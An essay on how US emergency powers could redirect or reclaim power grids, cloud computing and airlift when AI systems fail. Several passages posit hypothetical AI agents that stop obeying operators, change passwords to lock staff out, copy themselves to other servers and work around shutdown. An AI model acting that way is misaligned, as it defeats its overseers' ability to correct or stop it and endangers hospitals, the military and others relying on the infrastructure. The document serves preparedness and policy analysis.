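# Emergency powers to commandeer civilian power, cloud and transport, and whether they could take them back from failing AI systems

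## Six kinds of emergency power and what it would mean to reclaim infrastructure

In an emergency, most governments can make private companies serve the state before other customers. Many can also tell a company how to run its plant, order it to stop, or take the plant over. Legislatures wrote these powers mainly for wars, shortages and strikes, and assumed that the machinery would respond once the right person gave the order. That assumption becomes less certain as companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to run more of the operations of power grids, data centres and airlines.

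An American air base that must send a squadron overseas at short notice typically draws its electricity from the local utility. *The Hidden Security Challenge* (Belfer Center, 2026) reports that the US military, its installations and its suppliers rely almost exclusively on the civilian grid. The squadron's equipment leaves by commercial railroad and passes through civilian ports and airports, and its planners use digital logistics systems that link the military to private firms, as The Cipher Brief (2026) described for Pacific deployments. A separate Cipher Brief article adds that civilian-owned railroads, ports and airports would handle most of the troops and materiel in a large, rapid mobilization. General Randall Reed heads US Transportation Command, which arranges these movements, and calls its commercial partners the command's "Fourth Component". The command's planning is also changing,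 and DefenseScoop (2026) reported on its AI-enabled logistics work during the war with Iran.

Now suppose the software starts to fail. The AI system that balances the utility's supply and demand switches lines in ways its engineers cannot explain. At the cloud company that rents computing to the base, the AI agent managing the servers stops obeying commands. The airline that promised cargo planes cannot assign crews because its scheduling system is down. All three companies want to help, and the government has the legal power to require each of them to serve the base first, but the base could still end up without electricity, computing or planes.

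### From priority orders to intervention

Six kinds of power cover most of what governments can do to private infrastructure in an emergency. They are ordered roughly from least to most intrusive. The operator is the company whose staff and systems run the infrastructure day to day, and it is usually also the owner.

| Power | What the government does | Example | What the owner keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
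| Priority order (or rated order) | Backs an order that the supplier must accept and fill before its other orders | The cloud company must run the base's logistics software before it serves anyone else | Its property, staff and methods, but not the choice of whom to serve first |
| Allocation | Decides how users divide a scarce material, service or facility | Officials reserve part of a region's spare computing for defence and split the rest between hospitals and banks | The running of the business, but not the choice of who gets the scarce item |
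| Operating direction | Tells the owner how to run the infrastructure, while the owner's staff keep running it | Officials tell the utility to keep an old gas plant on line past its closing date | Its property and its place at the controls, but not the decision |
| Closure order | Orders the owner to stop or disconnect a facility or system | Officials tell the utility to disconnect a suspect control system | Its property, which now stands idle |
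| Seizure | Takes legal possession of a business or facility, with or without replacing those who run it | The government takes possession of the airline and asks its managers to stay | Often the daily work, but not possession |
| Intervention | Sends its own staff to act on a company's equipment or computers | Government engineers log in to the cloud company's servers and delete a program | Its property, and control of whatever the engineers leave alone |

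The ranking is only a rough guide. An airline may suffer less under a seizure that leaves its managers and flights in place than under an order that grounds its fleet. Intervention comes last because the state's own staff do the work, even though the state need not take any property. Under a priority order, an allocation, an operating direction or a closure order, the state controls the machinery only through the operator's staff. The same is true of a seizure that leaves those staff in their jobs.

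Some of the six powers come from the same law. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the American statutes that might apply to AI, lists a communications statute that allows either shutdown or seizure. It also describes how presidents have used the Defense Production Act, the main source of priority orders and allocation, for purposes as different as getting natural gas to California during its electricity crisis of 2000–2001 and ordering ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. American law places separate limits on seizure, and a president cannot assume that it is available whenever a milder order fails.

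A closure order can itself do harm, because operators who disconnect a dangerous controller must then run the substation without it. A recent American order takes this risk into account. In the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), an executive order of 26 August, President Trump authorized the Secretary of Energy to make owners isolate, disconnect, replace or remove certain foreign-supplied grid equipment. The Secretary must first consider reliability and safety, whether secure replacements exist, and whether essential service can continue.

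### Legal authority and working control

Legal authority is the right to decide what infrastructure does, and working control is the practical ability to carry out that decision. The distinction does not usually matter, because managers obey the law, staff obey managers and machines carry out staff commands. Emergency powers change who may give instructions, or which instructions managers must follow. If a machine has stopped responding to staff, a new instruction to managers will not change what it does. If the government seized the data centre in the example, the servers would still not respond to their administrators, and the government would have to find someone who could regain control of them.

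An intruder with stolen passwords, or an AI agent that its operator has told to stop, may also have working control of a substation without any right to it.

Reallocating infrastructure means changing who receives its output while it still works. Reclaiming it means restoring working human control when an AI system is running it badly or against its operator's wishes. A priority order for computing only reallocates, because it moves the base ahead of another customer while the data centre produces exactly as much as before. If the data centre produces nothing, the base gets nothing, even at the front of the queue.

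Priority orders can still help a government reclaim infrastructure, because repairs need supplies. A government could use one to get replacement controllers for the utility ahead of other buyers, or to claim the time of the few engineers who know the old equipment. This would speed up an effort to reclaim the grid, but the engineers would have to do the work, and an order could not provide their expertise if nobody had it.

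Another way to help the base is to leave the broken system alone and get the same service elsewhere. An asset is a particular thing, such as a control room or a data centre, and its function is what it does for people, such as keeping the runway lit. The base could light its runway from its own generators, move its logistics software to another company's data centre and hire planes from a second airline. This would restore the function with clean capacity, which the failing system has never touched, without reclaiming any asset. A government may need only priority orders and allocation to arrange it.

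How well this works depends on the infrastructure. Computing work can move to another site over a network if someone has kept a usable copy of the data. One airline's cargo plane is a fair substitute for another's. Electricity is harder to replace, since a substation serves the area around it and a base cannot simply switch to a grid in another state. Clean capacity may also be scarcer than it looks. If two airlines buy their scheduling system from the same vendor, a fault in that system can ground both.

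People who study AI emergencies weigh the two sides of this differently. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life as agents spread, and argues that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy. On that view, the function matters more than any one asset. Gruetzemacher (2026) also includes resilience, but alongside response, which means containing the AI system and neutralizing the threat. Both are worth having, because a base that has moved its software to a clean data centre has its logistics back, but the agent in the old data centre is still running and may be trying to get out.

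### Four ways the AI can fail

Which of these remedies the government needs depends on what has gone wrong. There are four types of failure, which differ mainly in who still has working control.

(a) *The AI system stops.* The airline's scheduling system goes down, and dispatchers assign crews by telephone. The work is slow, but nothing interferes with it. This is fallback operation, which means running infrastructure by hand or with simpler tools when its normal software is unavailable or untrusted. Its usefulness depends on how much of the normal load it can carry, and for how long.

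(b) *The AI system gives wrong outputs, but staff can override it.* The utility's system forecasts too little demand for the evening, and an engineer notices and enters her own figure. Staff retain working control as long as they notice such errors, which may be hard. The Cipher Brief warned that corrupted logistics data could hold up aircraft, and a planner who sees a plausible but false delivery date may have no reason to override it.

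(c) *Staff cannot get in, or can no longer run the plant without the AI.* The system may have changed the passwords. Or the people who knew how to switch the lines by hand may have retired, and the company may have seen no reason to replace them. The operator is willing to follow any lawful order but is unable to.

(d) *An AI agent acts against its operator and spreads to other machines.* An agent is an AI system that takes actions on its own rather than only answering questions. Here the cloud company's agent copies itself to other customers' servers and works around attempts to shut it down. The servers may have no faults, but they are running the agent's tasks. Taking back one server does not end the emergency, because the agent is still running on others.

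One type of failure can turn into another. Engineers who distrust a type (b) system may rightly switch it off, then discover within the hour that they cannot keep the grid stable without it. They then have a type (c) failure, which already existed but which nobody had tested for.

Much of the writing on AI emergencies concerns "loss of control", which is narrower than infrastructure failure. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research institute RAND, defines it as situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Type (d) fits this definition well if the agent is general-purpose. Type (a) does not fit because a system that has stopped needs no constraining, and type (b) does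 not because the staff's oversight still works. Type (c) fits when a general-purpose agent has shut out its operators, but not when nobody remembers how to run the grid without a specialized program. The base loses power in either case, so a government that planned only for loss of control would leave out emergencies that its utilities may be more likely to have.

For cases that do meet the RAND report's definition, Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for starting an emergency response. They consider firewalls, malware detection and similar defenses essential but possibly insufficient, and they warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. A legal power that takes a week to invoke could therefore come too late to help.

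Some of the outcome is settled long before that. Since nobody yet understands well how an AI system's capabilities and tendencies lead to loss of control, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) concentrates on external factors that people can set: where an operator deploys the system, what tools and resources it can use, and what it has permission to do. A utility, for example, would decide whether the AI may open a circuit breaker itself or only recommend that an engineer do it. If it may only recommend, a bad decision will probably stay a failure of type (b).

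### What a declaration of emergency does

A president who declares a national emergency in response to any of these failures gains only the powers that existing statutes grant. The Constitution gives the president no express emergency powers, and Congress supplies most emergency powers through particular statutes, as Goitein (2025) explains in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*. Many of these powers lie dormant until the president formally declares a national emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2019). Even then, the president must name the provisions he intends to act under before using any of them, according to *Emergency Statutes That Do Not Expressly Require a National Emergency Declaration* (2016), from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, counts 137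 statutory powers that a presidential declaration may unlock, and 13 more that become available if Congress makes the declaration.

The Supreme Court applied this point in February 2026. President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and had imposed tariffs under a statute that gives presidents wide economic powers in an emergency. The Court held, by six votes to three, that the statute did not authorize tariffs (Hickey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump’s Emergency Power Tariffs*). The August grid order rests on the same statute, and its reach is similarly limited. It would not apply if the utility's failing AI came from an American company and ran on American equipment, even though the national emergency over the grid would be in force.

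Political speech can blur the difference between calling something an emergency and legally declaring one. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, called AI a "national emergency" on the Senate floor and asked Congress to act immediately, according to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”*. His speech activated no emergency powers, because only the president or Congress can make a declaration with legal effect.

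Some emergency powers need no declaration. The Congressional Research Service distinguishes statutes that lie dormant until an emergency is declared from those a president can use at any time, citing the Defense Production Act as an example of the latter.

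## The Defense Production Act: priority orders and allocation

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950 to supply the Korean War. Later administrations have used it to expand missile production and speed up deliveries of baby formula, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Three of its original seven titles remain. Title I lets the President give certain orders priority and allocate scarce goods and services. Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies for companies that expand production. Title VII contains definitions and several smaller powers.

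Title III money could pay for spare data centers or a stock of transformers, but the government would have to spend it well before they were needed. A government whose cloud provider had just failed would turn to Title I.

The government could probably show easily that the failure concerned the national defense. The Act defines that term to cover military activity, energy production, homeland security, emergency preparedness, and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. Restoring a grid or a major data center that has lost its control software clearly fits the last of these.

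### What the President may order

Section 101(a) gives the President two powers. The first lets him require a company to perform certain contracts before all its others, if he considers this "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". It also lets him require any company he finds capable of the work to accept such a contract, even if it has no existing business with the government.

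The second power is allocation. The President may divide up materials, services and facilities in whatever manner and on whatever conditions he considers necessary or appropriate. Administrations have seldom used this power in recent decades, but in April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to hold back exports of masks and gloves for domestic use.

The priority power does not cover contracts of employment. The government can require an engineering firm to put a government contract ahead of its other work, but it cannot use the Act to order a particular engineer to come to work.

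Section 101(b) requires the President to make two findings before the government can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, as opposed to buying what it needs for itself. He must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet defense needs without dislocating the civilian market badly enough to cause "appreciable hardship". The section refers to materials, and computing rented over a network looks more like a service, so it is unclear whether these findings would be required to ration cloud capacity.

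Section 101(c), which is specific to energy, allows priority orders and allocation for materials, equipment and services to maximize domestic energy supplies. The President must find that these goods and services are scarce, critical and essential to producing, moving or conserving energy, or to building and maintaining energy facilities, and that the work cannot reasonably go ahead without this authority. This provision could authorize an order for the utility's replacement controllers.

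### How an order reaches a supplier

Presidents rarely use these powers themselves. Executive Order 13603, which President Obama signed in 2012, divides them among six departments. Energy received authority over energy, Transportation over civil transport, Health and Human Services over health resources, Agriculture over food, and Defense over water. Commerce received everything else, including cloud computing. In September 2026, President Trump changed the energy part so that the Interior and Energy departments can each use certain energy powers independently, according to the local news report *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026).

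Before anyone can use the delegated powers for a program, a senior official must determine in writing that it promotes the national defense. The Secretary of Defense does this for military programs, the Secretary of Energy for energy programs and the Secretary of Homeland Security for most others.

The Commerce Department runs the most widely used set of rules, the Defense Priorities and Allocations System. An order under it must carry a rating, a specific delivery date ("as soon as possible" does not count), a signature and a statement that the supplier has to follow the rules. The rating is either DO or DX. A DO order goes ahead of all unrated orders, and a DX order goes ahead of DO and unrated orders. The Defense Department reserves DX for its most important programs and places hundreds of thousands of DO orders in a typical year.

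The rating then travels down the supply chain. A cloud company that needs new servers to fill a rated order must place rated orders with its own suppliers, who must do the same with theirs. This part of the system is the most likely to help with repairs, because manufacturers must move the cloud company forward when it would otherwise have been at the back of a long queue.

Suppliers normally have 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. In an emergency, the order can set a much shorter limit, but it must allow at least six hours if the hazard has already occurred and twelve if it is imminent. Even in six hours, an AI agent that is copying itself between servers could do a great deal.

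### When a supplier may refuse

The rules on refusal are in section 700.13 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. A supplier must reject a rated order if it cannot deliver by the required date, and must then offer the earliest date it can. It cannot reject a rated order because it has promised the same capacity to unrated customers, since rated orders are meant to displace unrated ones. A supplier must also reject a DO order that would interfere with rated orders it has already accepted.

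Other refusals are optional. A supplier may refuse a buyer that will not meet its regular terms of sale or payment, or an order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform. It may also generally refuse to sell an item it makes only for its own use, if it has sold none in the past two years. Commerce has some room to narrow these exceptions, because they apply only unless it directs otherwise, but neither it nor the President can sensibly find a company "capable" of doing something that nobody knows how to do.

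If a cloud company's engineers did not know how to restore a crashed data center by Friday, the rules would require the company to reject a rated order with that deadline and name a later date. If an AI agent that its staff did not understand had caused the crash, any date would be a guess.

A company that willfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $10,000, and those responsible face up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a large cloud provider. The government can also ask a court to order compliance, which is likely to matter more.

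Section 707 protects companies from damages for acts or failures that result from complying with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Displaced customers often bear the cost. During the Vietnam War, McDonnell Douglas delivered dozens of passenger jets late to Eastern Air Lines while military production took precedence. A jury awarded the airline about $24.5 million, but a federal appeals court overturned the award in 1976, partly because it read the Act's protection to cover informal government pressure as well as formal orders. The Supreme Court held in *Hercules v. United States* (1996) that Section 707 gives a company a defense against liability but no right to reimbursement from the government.

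### Agreements, information and the lost power to requisition

Title VII has two powers that could help in an AI failure. One lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives them a defense against antitrust claims. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reported that President Trump invoked this power in June 2026 to bring munitions makers together over bottlenecks exposed by the war with Iran. Rival cloud companies could use such an agreement to share spare capacity, warnings about a spreading AI agent, or the few people who understood the agent. The companies would have to consent, but they might well do so after a serious failure.

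The other lets the government demand information from companies. President Biden used it in a 2023 order requiring AI developers to report on the training of their largest models, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. A government could use the same power to find out which utilities run the same control software, preferably before that software fails. Title VII also provides for a volunteer pool of industry executives whom the government can call into service, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) notes, but the Act does little else to supply expertise.

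Title II of the original 1950 Act also let the President requisition equipment, supplies, materials and facilities, and pay for them, when the need was immediate and he had exhausted other ways to get them on fair terms. Congress let that title lapse in 1953, so the Act now lets the government direct a company's output but not take its machinery. If a data center's operator refuses to cooperate, or is too disorganized to do so, officials who want to take possession of the data center must find another law. The history of wartime plant seizures shows that the laws they might try have their own limits.

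A government that could requisition a healthy data center could install its own staff there, which it cannot do under Title I.

### California gas, ventilators and meat plants

The Act's best-known civilian uses show how much depended on what suppliers could already do.

In January 2001 Pacific Gas and Electric, the main utility in northern California, was running out of money because it paid far more for wholesale electricity than state regulators let it charge. Gas suppliers feared that it would not pay them and prepared to stop deliveries. On 19 January the Clinton administration ordered them to keep selling to the utility, relying on the Defense Production Act and a natural gas statute. The Bush administration extended the order until 7 February. The order kept gas flowing because the gas existed, the pipelines were sound, and the only obstacle was the sellers' reluctance. It did not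 improve the utility's finances, and the company filed for bankruptcy in April.

The ventilator orders of 2020 show that a rated order can speed up a willing manufacturer with a capable partner, but they are much weaker evidence that the government can make a company invent a product. General Motors did not make ventilators, but on 27 March President Trump directed the Secretary of Health and Human Services to require the company to accept and prioritize ventilator contracts. In April the department gave it a rated contract worth $489.4 million for 30,000 machines. GM had already begun converting a plant in Indiana with Ventec, a small company that had a working design, so it had no reason to claim that it could refuse an order for an item it did not supply. Even with everyone's cooperation, the full delivery took about five months and finished around the end of August.

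The federal meat-plant order was less of a command to stay open than its publicity led many people to believe. COVID-19 outbreaks had closed several large slaughterhouses by late April 2020. President Trump's Executive Order 13917 declared meat and poultry scarce and critical, and delegated Title I powers over them to the Secretary of Agriculture, who was to keep plants operating in line with federal health guidance. When relatives of workers who had died later sued Tyson Foods, the company argued that it had been acting under federal direction. A federal appeals court disagreed in 2022, finding that the government had at most strongly encouraged Tyson to keep its plants open and that nobody had told the company it must.

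Plants did reopen, and production largely recovered by the summer. It is hard to say how much the executive order helped, since companies were also adding barriers and testing and had strong commercial reasons to restart. In the meantime, output was limited by the number of people well enough to work, and the Act gives no power to order people to work. A utility that had lost the people who could run its network by hand would have the same problem, probably for longer, since it takes years to train a grid operator.

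### A rated order for cloud capacity

Suppose the cloud company in the earlier example runs three data centers in one region, each with 10,000 servers, and customers use 27,000 of the 30,000. The AI agent that manages one center stops obeying commands, and the company loses all 10,000 servers there. Those servers ran the air base's logistics software (4,000 servers), records for a group of hospitals (3,000) and work for various businesses (2,000). The two healthy centers have 2,000 spare servers between them, which the company gives to the hospitals.

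The Defense Department then places a DO order for the 4,000 servers that the logistics software needs. Later, an authorized agency places another for the hospitals.

| Servers in use | Before the failure | After it, with no order | Rated order for logistics | Rated orders for logistics and hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military logistics | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Hospital records | 3,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
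| Other businesses | 20,000 | 18,000 | 14,000 | 13,000 |
| Total | 27,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |

The total after the failure is 20,000 in every column. Each order moves the shortage of 7,000 servers onto others, in this case shops, banks and small firms whose own data centers were working. They would probably have no claim against the cloud company for interruptions the orders caused.

The first order also lets the company choose whose work to displace. It could have taken some of the 4,000 servers from the hospitals, which had no rating at that point. To control who loses servers as well as who gains them, officials need either more rated orders or an allocation. An allocation would let them set every customer's share at once, but someone in Commerce would have to know, within hours, which of several thousand customers were running something that people's lives depended on. It seems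 doubtful that anyone has such a list.

This was a favorable case, because the table assumes that the base has a usable copy of its data outside the failed center and that the company still controls the tools for moving work between centers. If the same agent manages all three, the staff may be unable to carry out the order even though 20,000 servers are running. And if the agent is spreading, moving the logistics software to a neighboring center could expose it to the agent. The government would do better to place the order with a different cloud company, which Title I allows as long as that company sells the kind of service the software needs.

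None of these orders changes what the agent in the first center is doing. Priority ratings could bring in replacement hardware or a security firm sooner, but someone would still have to work out how to stop the agent.

### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

In February 2026 the Defense Department threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, an AI company. Anthropic supplied its AI model, Claude, for use on the department's classified networks, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes and gave the company until 27 February to agree. Officials said that if it refused, he might cancel its contract, designate it a supply-chain risk, or invoke the Act to force it to comply. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. He also pointed out that the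 last two threats contradicted each other, since the supply-chain designation implied that Claude was a danger to national security and invoking the Act implied that it was essential to it.

When the deadline passed, the government did not invoke the Act. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. Anthropic sued in two courts. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the company was likely to show that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its public stance. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation, made under a separate statute, while it considered the case. Neither ruling decided what Title I can compel.

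The legal question remains interesting because the demand could have meant two rather different things.

The department might have wanted the same Claude without the restrictions in the contract. The government has a respectable argument here, because Anthropic already sells Claude as a service and section 101(a) exists to make unwilling companies sell to the government. Anthropic could reply that a supplier may refuse a buyer who rejects its regular terms, which include limits on use, but it is debatable whether those limits count as terms "of sale or payment". Commerce could also try to direct the company to accept anyway, or the government could use its allocation power, which allows it to set conditions.

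The department might instead have wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude so that it would no longer refuse certain tasks. The government's case for this is much weaker. Title I mostly governs which customer comes first, and a retrained model would be a product Anthropic does not supply. The government could cite GM's ventilators, but GM was willing to make them. Anthropic could also argue that making its staff write a model's values to order raises free-speech problems. Courts may also want clearer language from Congress before finding such a large power in a 1950 statute, particularly after the Supreme Court's tariff decision that same month.

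A failing AI system raises the same problem, because repaired software is also a changed product. But the government would rarely need to show that it can compel the repair. An operator whose system is down would already want to supply a working version, but none would exist.

### Expiry in December 2026 and the proposed emergency conditions

Most of the Act is temporary, and Congress has renewed parts of it at least 53 times, by the Congressional Research Service's count. The latest renewal, in section 2004 of the stopgap spending bill H.R. 6500, moves the expiry date from 30 September 2026 to 11 December 2026, according to the text Congress printed in its record on 1 September. President Trump signed the bill on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

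That date still stood in early December. The House passed the annual defense authorization bill, which carried the previous renewal, in July, but a Senate vote to open debate on it failed and the two chambers had not agreed on a text by November, according to The Rio Times' *What a Lame-Duck Congress Can Still Pass* (2026). That bill and any new spending law were still pending on 3 December, according to The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026). CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported that another stopgap looked inevitable, and the White House had suggested one that could run to 31 March. A new stopgap could extend the Act again, as the September law did, but only if it included an express provision.

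A lapse would end the power to issue new priority orders and allocations under Title I. The liability shield and the voluntary agreements would survive, since they are among the few provisions with no expiry date. The Act was out of force in October and November 2025, and from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War. During the earlier lapse, the first President Bush used other statutes to keep military orders moving. Those statutes serve the armed forces, so they would do little for a hospital that needed cloud capacity during a lapse.

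A longer renewal, H.R. 7688, is before Congress and would extend the Act to September 2031. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, but it had no companion bill in the Senate by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service. Like any unfinished bill, it will have to be reintroduced if it does not pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 (The Indian Express, *US Congress lame-duck session explained*, 2026).

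The bill would let the President use at least some Title I powers only to address a national emergency he had declared, a natural disaster declared under the Stafford Act (the main disaster-relief law), or a public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service reads this as a condition on Title I's priority powers in general. But the bill itself, the U.S. Congress' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), places the new conditions inside section 101(b), which restricts only control of the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. On that wording, the Defense Department could keep placing ordinary rated orders without an emergency, and the conditions would apply only when officials wanted to ration a material for everyone. The wording seems the better guide, although a court might give weight to how the committee understood the bill.

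The bill would also delete "or appropriate" from section 101(a), so the President would have to consider an order necessary before issuing it. It would limit control of the civilian market to one year, with a possible 180-day extension, and raise the maximum fine from $10,000 to $100,000. In an AI failure, the emergency condition would probably not delay the government much, since a president can declare a national emergency with a signature.

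### The European Union's voluntary version

The European Union has a milder counterpart in its Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, which has applied since May 2026. The member states' governments, acting through the Council, must first activate an emergency mode. If crisis-relevant goods then run seriously short, the European Commission may send companies "priority-rated requests" to make or supply them.

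A company may decline the request. If it accepts, it must put the request ahead of its other contracts, and it is protected from liability to customers whose contracts it breaches as a result. The Commission can fine it if it then deliberately or negligently fails to deliver. An American supplier that receives a rated order has the same duties, but it usually cannot refuse the order.

The European requests also cover less, since they concern only goods. They probably couldn't be used for cloud capacity, although they might cover replacement servers. The law excludes energy products and semiconductors, which have their own rules. The EU's Chips Act of 2023, for instance, lets the Commission compel certain chipmakers to put crisis orders first.

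When an AI system fails, the freedom to decline may matter less than it seems. A cloud company that has lost a data center usually wants help, and its competitors may be willing to rent it capacity. They would want the state to protect them legally if they broke promises to other customers, and the European law can do that for goods without compelling anyone. The law's restriction to goods is the larger gap, because the quickest substitute for a failed data center is computing capacity in another one, which is a service.

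## The Civil Reserve Air Fleet and sealift: transport pledged in advance

A rated order can surprise the supplier that receives it, but for air and sea transport the US government prefers to settle the terms years ahead. The Civil Reserve Air Fleet consists of passenger and cargo planes that American airlines promise by contract to make available to the military in an emergency. The planes fly ordinary commercial routes until the military calls for them.

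*A History of the Civil Reserve Air Fleet* (Crackel, 1998) describes more than four years of planning, much of which officials spent arguing over whether to hire the airlines' services or militarize their planes and pilots. The Air Force accepted contracts only under pressure from a mobilization board, and the Defense and Commerce departments created the fleet in December 1951. No major airline signed a standby contract until 1959.

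### What the airlines promise and what they receive

To join the international part of the fleet, an airline must pledge at least 40 percent of its suitable aircraft and maintain four flight-deck crews for each one, according to the 521st Air Mobility Operations Wing's fact sheet *Civil Reserve Air Fleet* (August 2021). Four crews let a plane keep flying while most of its pilots rest. In return, the airline can compete for the military's peacetime charter business. Members of the fleet carried more than 90 percent of the military's passengers and 40 percent of its cargo from day to day, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Still Delivering … After All These Years* (2024).

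The Congressional Research Service's *Afghanistan Evacuation* (2021) traces the fleet's legal basis to the allocation power in Title I of the Defense Production Act. But the contracts seem able to work without that power, since the Pentagon made its largest call on the fleet in January 1991, when the Act had lapsed.

The military can activate the fleet in three stages. The figures below are for early 2003. They come from Government Executive's *Defense taps commercial aircraft for Middle East deployments* (2003) and, for Stage I, from Gilmore's *DoD Activates Commercial Airlift Reserves for Troops* (2003).

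| Stage | Intended for | Aircraft committed in early 2003 | Activated |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Minor regional crises and disaster relief | 78 | 1990, 2003, 2021 |
| II | A major war in one region | 291 | 1991 |
| III | National mobilization | 927 | Never |

The head of US Transportation Command can activate any stage with the defense secretary's approval, according to Air Mobility Command's March 2025 fact sheet, *Civil Reserve Air Fleet*. The pilots' union ALPA, however, has said that only the President or Congress can order Stage III, after declaring a national emergency. The military's account is probably the better guide to the formal rule, although a president mobilizing the whole country would presumably have declared an emergency anyway. Once the military assigns a mission, the airline has 24 to 72 hours to have a plane and crew ready, depending on the stage.

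The fleet has become much smaller since 2003. An often-quoted figure of 450 aircraft from 24 airlines dates from August 2021. By September 2024 there were 441 aircraft from 27 airlines. General Reed told the Senate in March 2026 that 29 airlines were under contract, the most on record, and that activation would add 253 aircraft to the military's airlift between regions. The figure of 253 doesn't show that the fleet suddenly shrank, because it probably leaves out planes pledged for shorter or domestic routes. In 2021, only 268 of the 450 aircraft belonged to the long-range section.

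A paper from the Mitchell Institute (2025), an airpower research group, argues for a larger fleet. It says the current fleet includes less than 7 percent of the more than 7,000 planes that U.S. airlines fly, according to Defense Daily's *Increase In CRAF Planes Would Bolster USAF Airlift For Pacific, Paper Says*. Growth may be difficult because manufacturers are not building enough large aircraft to meet demand. Aviation Week's *USAF: Widebody Underproduction May Hamper Civil Reserve Air Fleet* reported that the Air Force's mobility chief recently warned this shortage could make the fleet less dependable.

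### Three activations

The fleet's largest test came after Iraq invaded Kuwait. President George H. W. Bush activated it on 17 August 1990, and it stayed active until 24 May 1991. In that time the airlines flew 5,460 missions for $1.4 billion and moved 726,000 people and 230,000 tons of freight, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation. The preface to Crackel's history gives about 400,000 troops and 355,000 tons for the first 165 days alone. The longer period could explain the foundation's higher passenger count but not its lower cargo count, so either at least one cargo figure is wrong or the two measure different things. The preface also estimates that the fleet had moved 60 percent of the troops and 25 percent of the cargo by May 1991.

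The next activation, for the invasion of Iraq, came in February 2003. The U.S. Air Force's *Reserve air fleet call-up ending* (2003) says that Stage I began on 8 February and that the planes would be released on 18 June. The Congressional Research Service dates the activation to February 2002, but this appears to be a slip, since the Pentagon's news story about the order is dated 10 February 2003. The order covered 47 passenger planes and 31 cargo planes from 22 airlines. The military began with only the passenger planes, which took troops to the region. It may never have needed the cargo planes, because Air Mobility Command's *AMC thanks CRAF employees for 'significant' contributions* calls the whole activation "Passenger Stage 1".

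On 22 August 2021 the defense secretary ordered an activation to help carry people leaving Afghanistan. Transportation Command had begun discussing a possible activation with airlines on 16 August, according to Janes. Six airlines supplied 18 aircraft, which were all that Stage I then contained. Military planes flew evacuees from Kabul to bases in safer countries, and the airlines, which did not fly into Kabul, carried them onward. By 13 September, the day after the activation ended, American commercial aircraft had made more than 420 flights, according to Air Force Times' *The Air Force evacuated 124,000 people from Afghanistan* (2021), which counts volunteers as well as activated planes. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *The DoD's Use of the Civil Reserve Air Fleet* (2022) found that Transportation Command had activated the aircraft on time, and it made no recommendations.

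Activations are rare because the military asks for volunteers first. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Transportation Command gave the airlines a classified briefing and asked for help. Five companies agreed, and typically flew five or six freighters a day into Poland. Volunteers also met the command's need for flights to Israel after October 2023.

This is good evidence that the fleet can add working aircraft quickly. But none of the three emergencies began inside an airline, so we can learn little from them about airlines whose own systems have failed.

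### Who controls an activated aircraft

After an activation, Air Mobility Command, the Air Force arm of Transportation Command, decides where the planes go and what they carry. The airlines keep their civil status, follow civil aviation rules, and operate and maintain the aircraft with their own resources. They also keep "operational control", which in aviation law means the authority to start, conduct and end a flight. According to the 2025 fact sheet, airlines also have a "first right of refusal based on operational risk", which apparently lets them turn down a mission they consider too dangerous.

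The military therefore depends on the airline's dispatchers, maintenance records, flight-planning tools and crew-scheduling software, and any fault in them can affect its missions. If the software underestimates the fuel a flight needs, it will make the same error when the flight is a military mission. A pilot or dispatcher may notice the error and refuse the flight, and the airline would be justified in using its right of refusal, but the military would still be short of a plane.

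Suppose the airline in the earlier example has pledged six cargo planes, with 24 crews to fly them, and its scheduling system fails on the day of the activation. Its staff could not rebuild a schedule for several thousand pilots by telephone, but they might manage one for 24 crews if they could find out where each crew was and how long it had rested. Even this might be impossible if that information existed only in the failed system. If they succeeded, the airline could cancel most of its commercial flights and still fly the military ones. The activation would have shifted the airline's small capacity to work without the scheduling system to military flights, but it would not have repaired the system.

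The military could also turn to another airline. During the war with Iran, DefenseScoop quoted Reed as saying that the command never plans around "a single point of success". Its 29 contracts give it plenty of choice, but less when airlines share a software supplier, as many did when a faulty security update disrupted air travel in July 2024.

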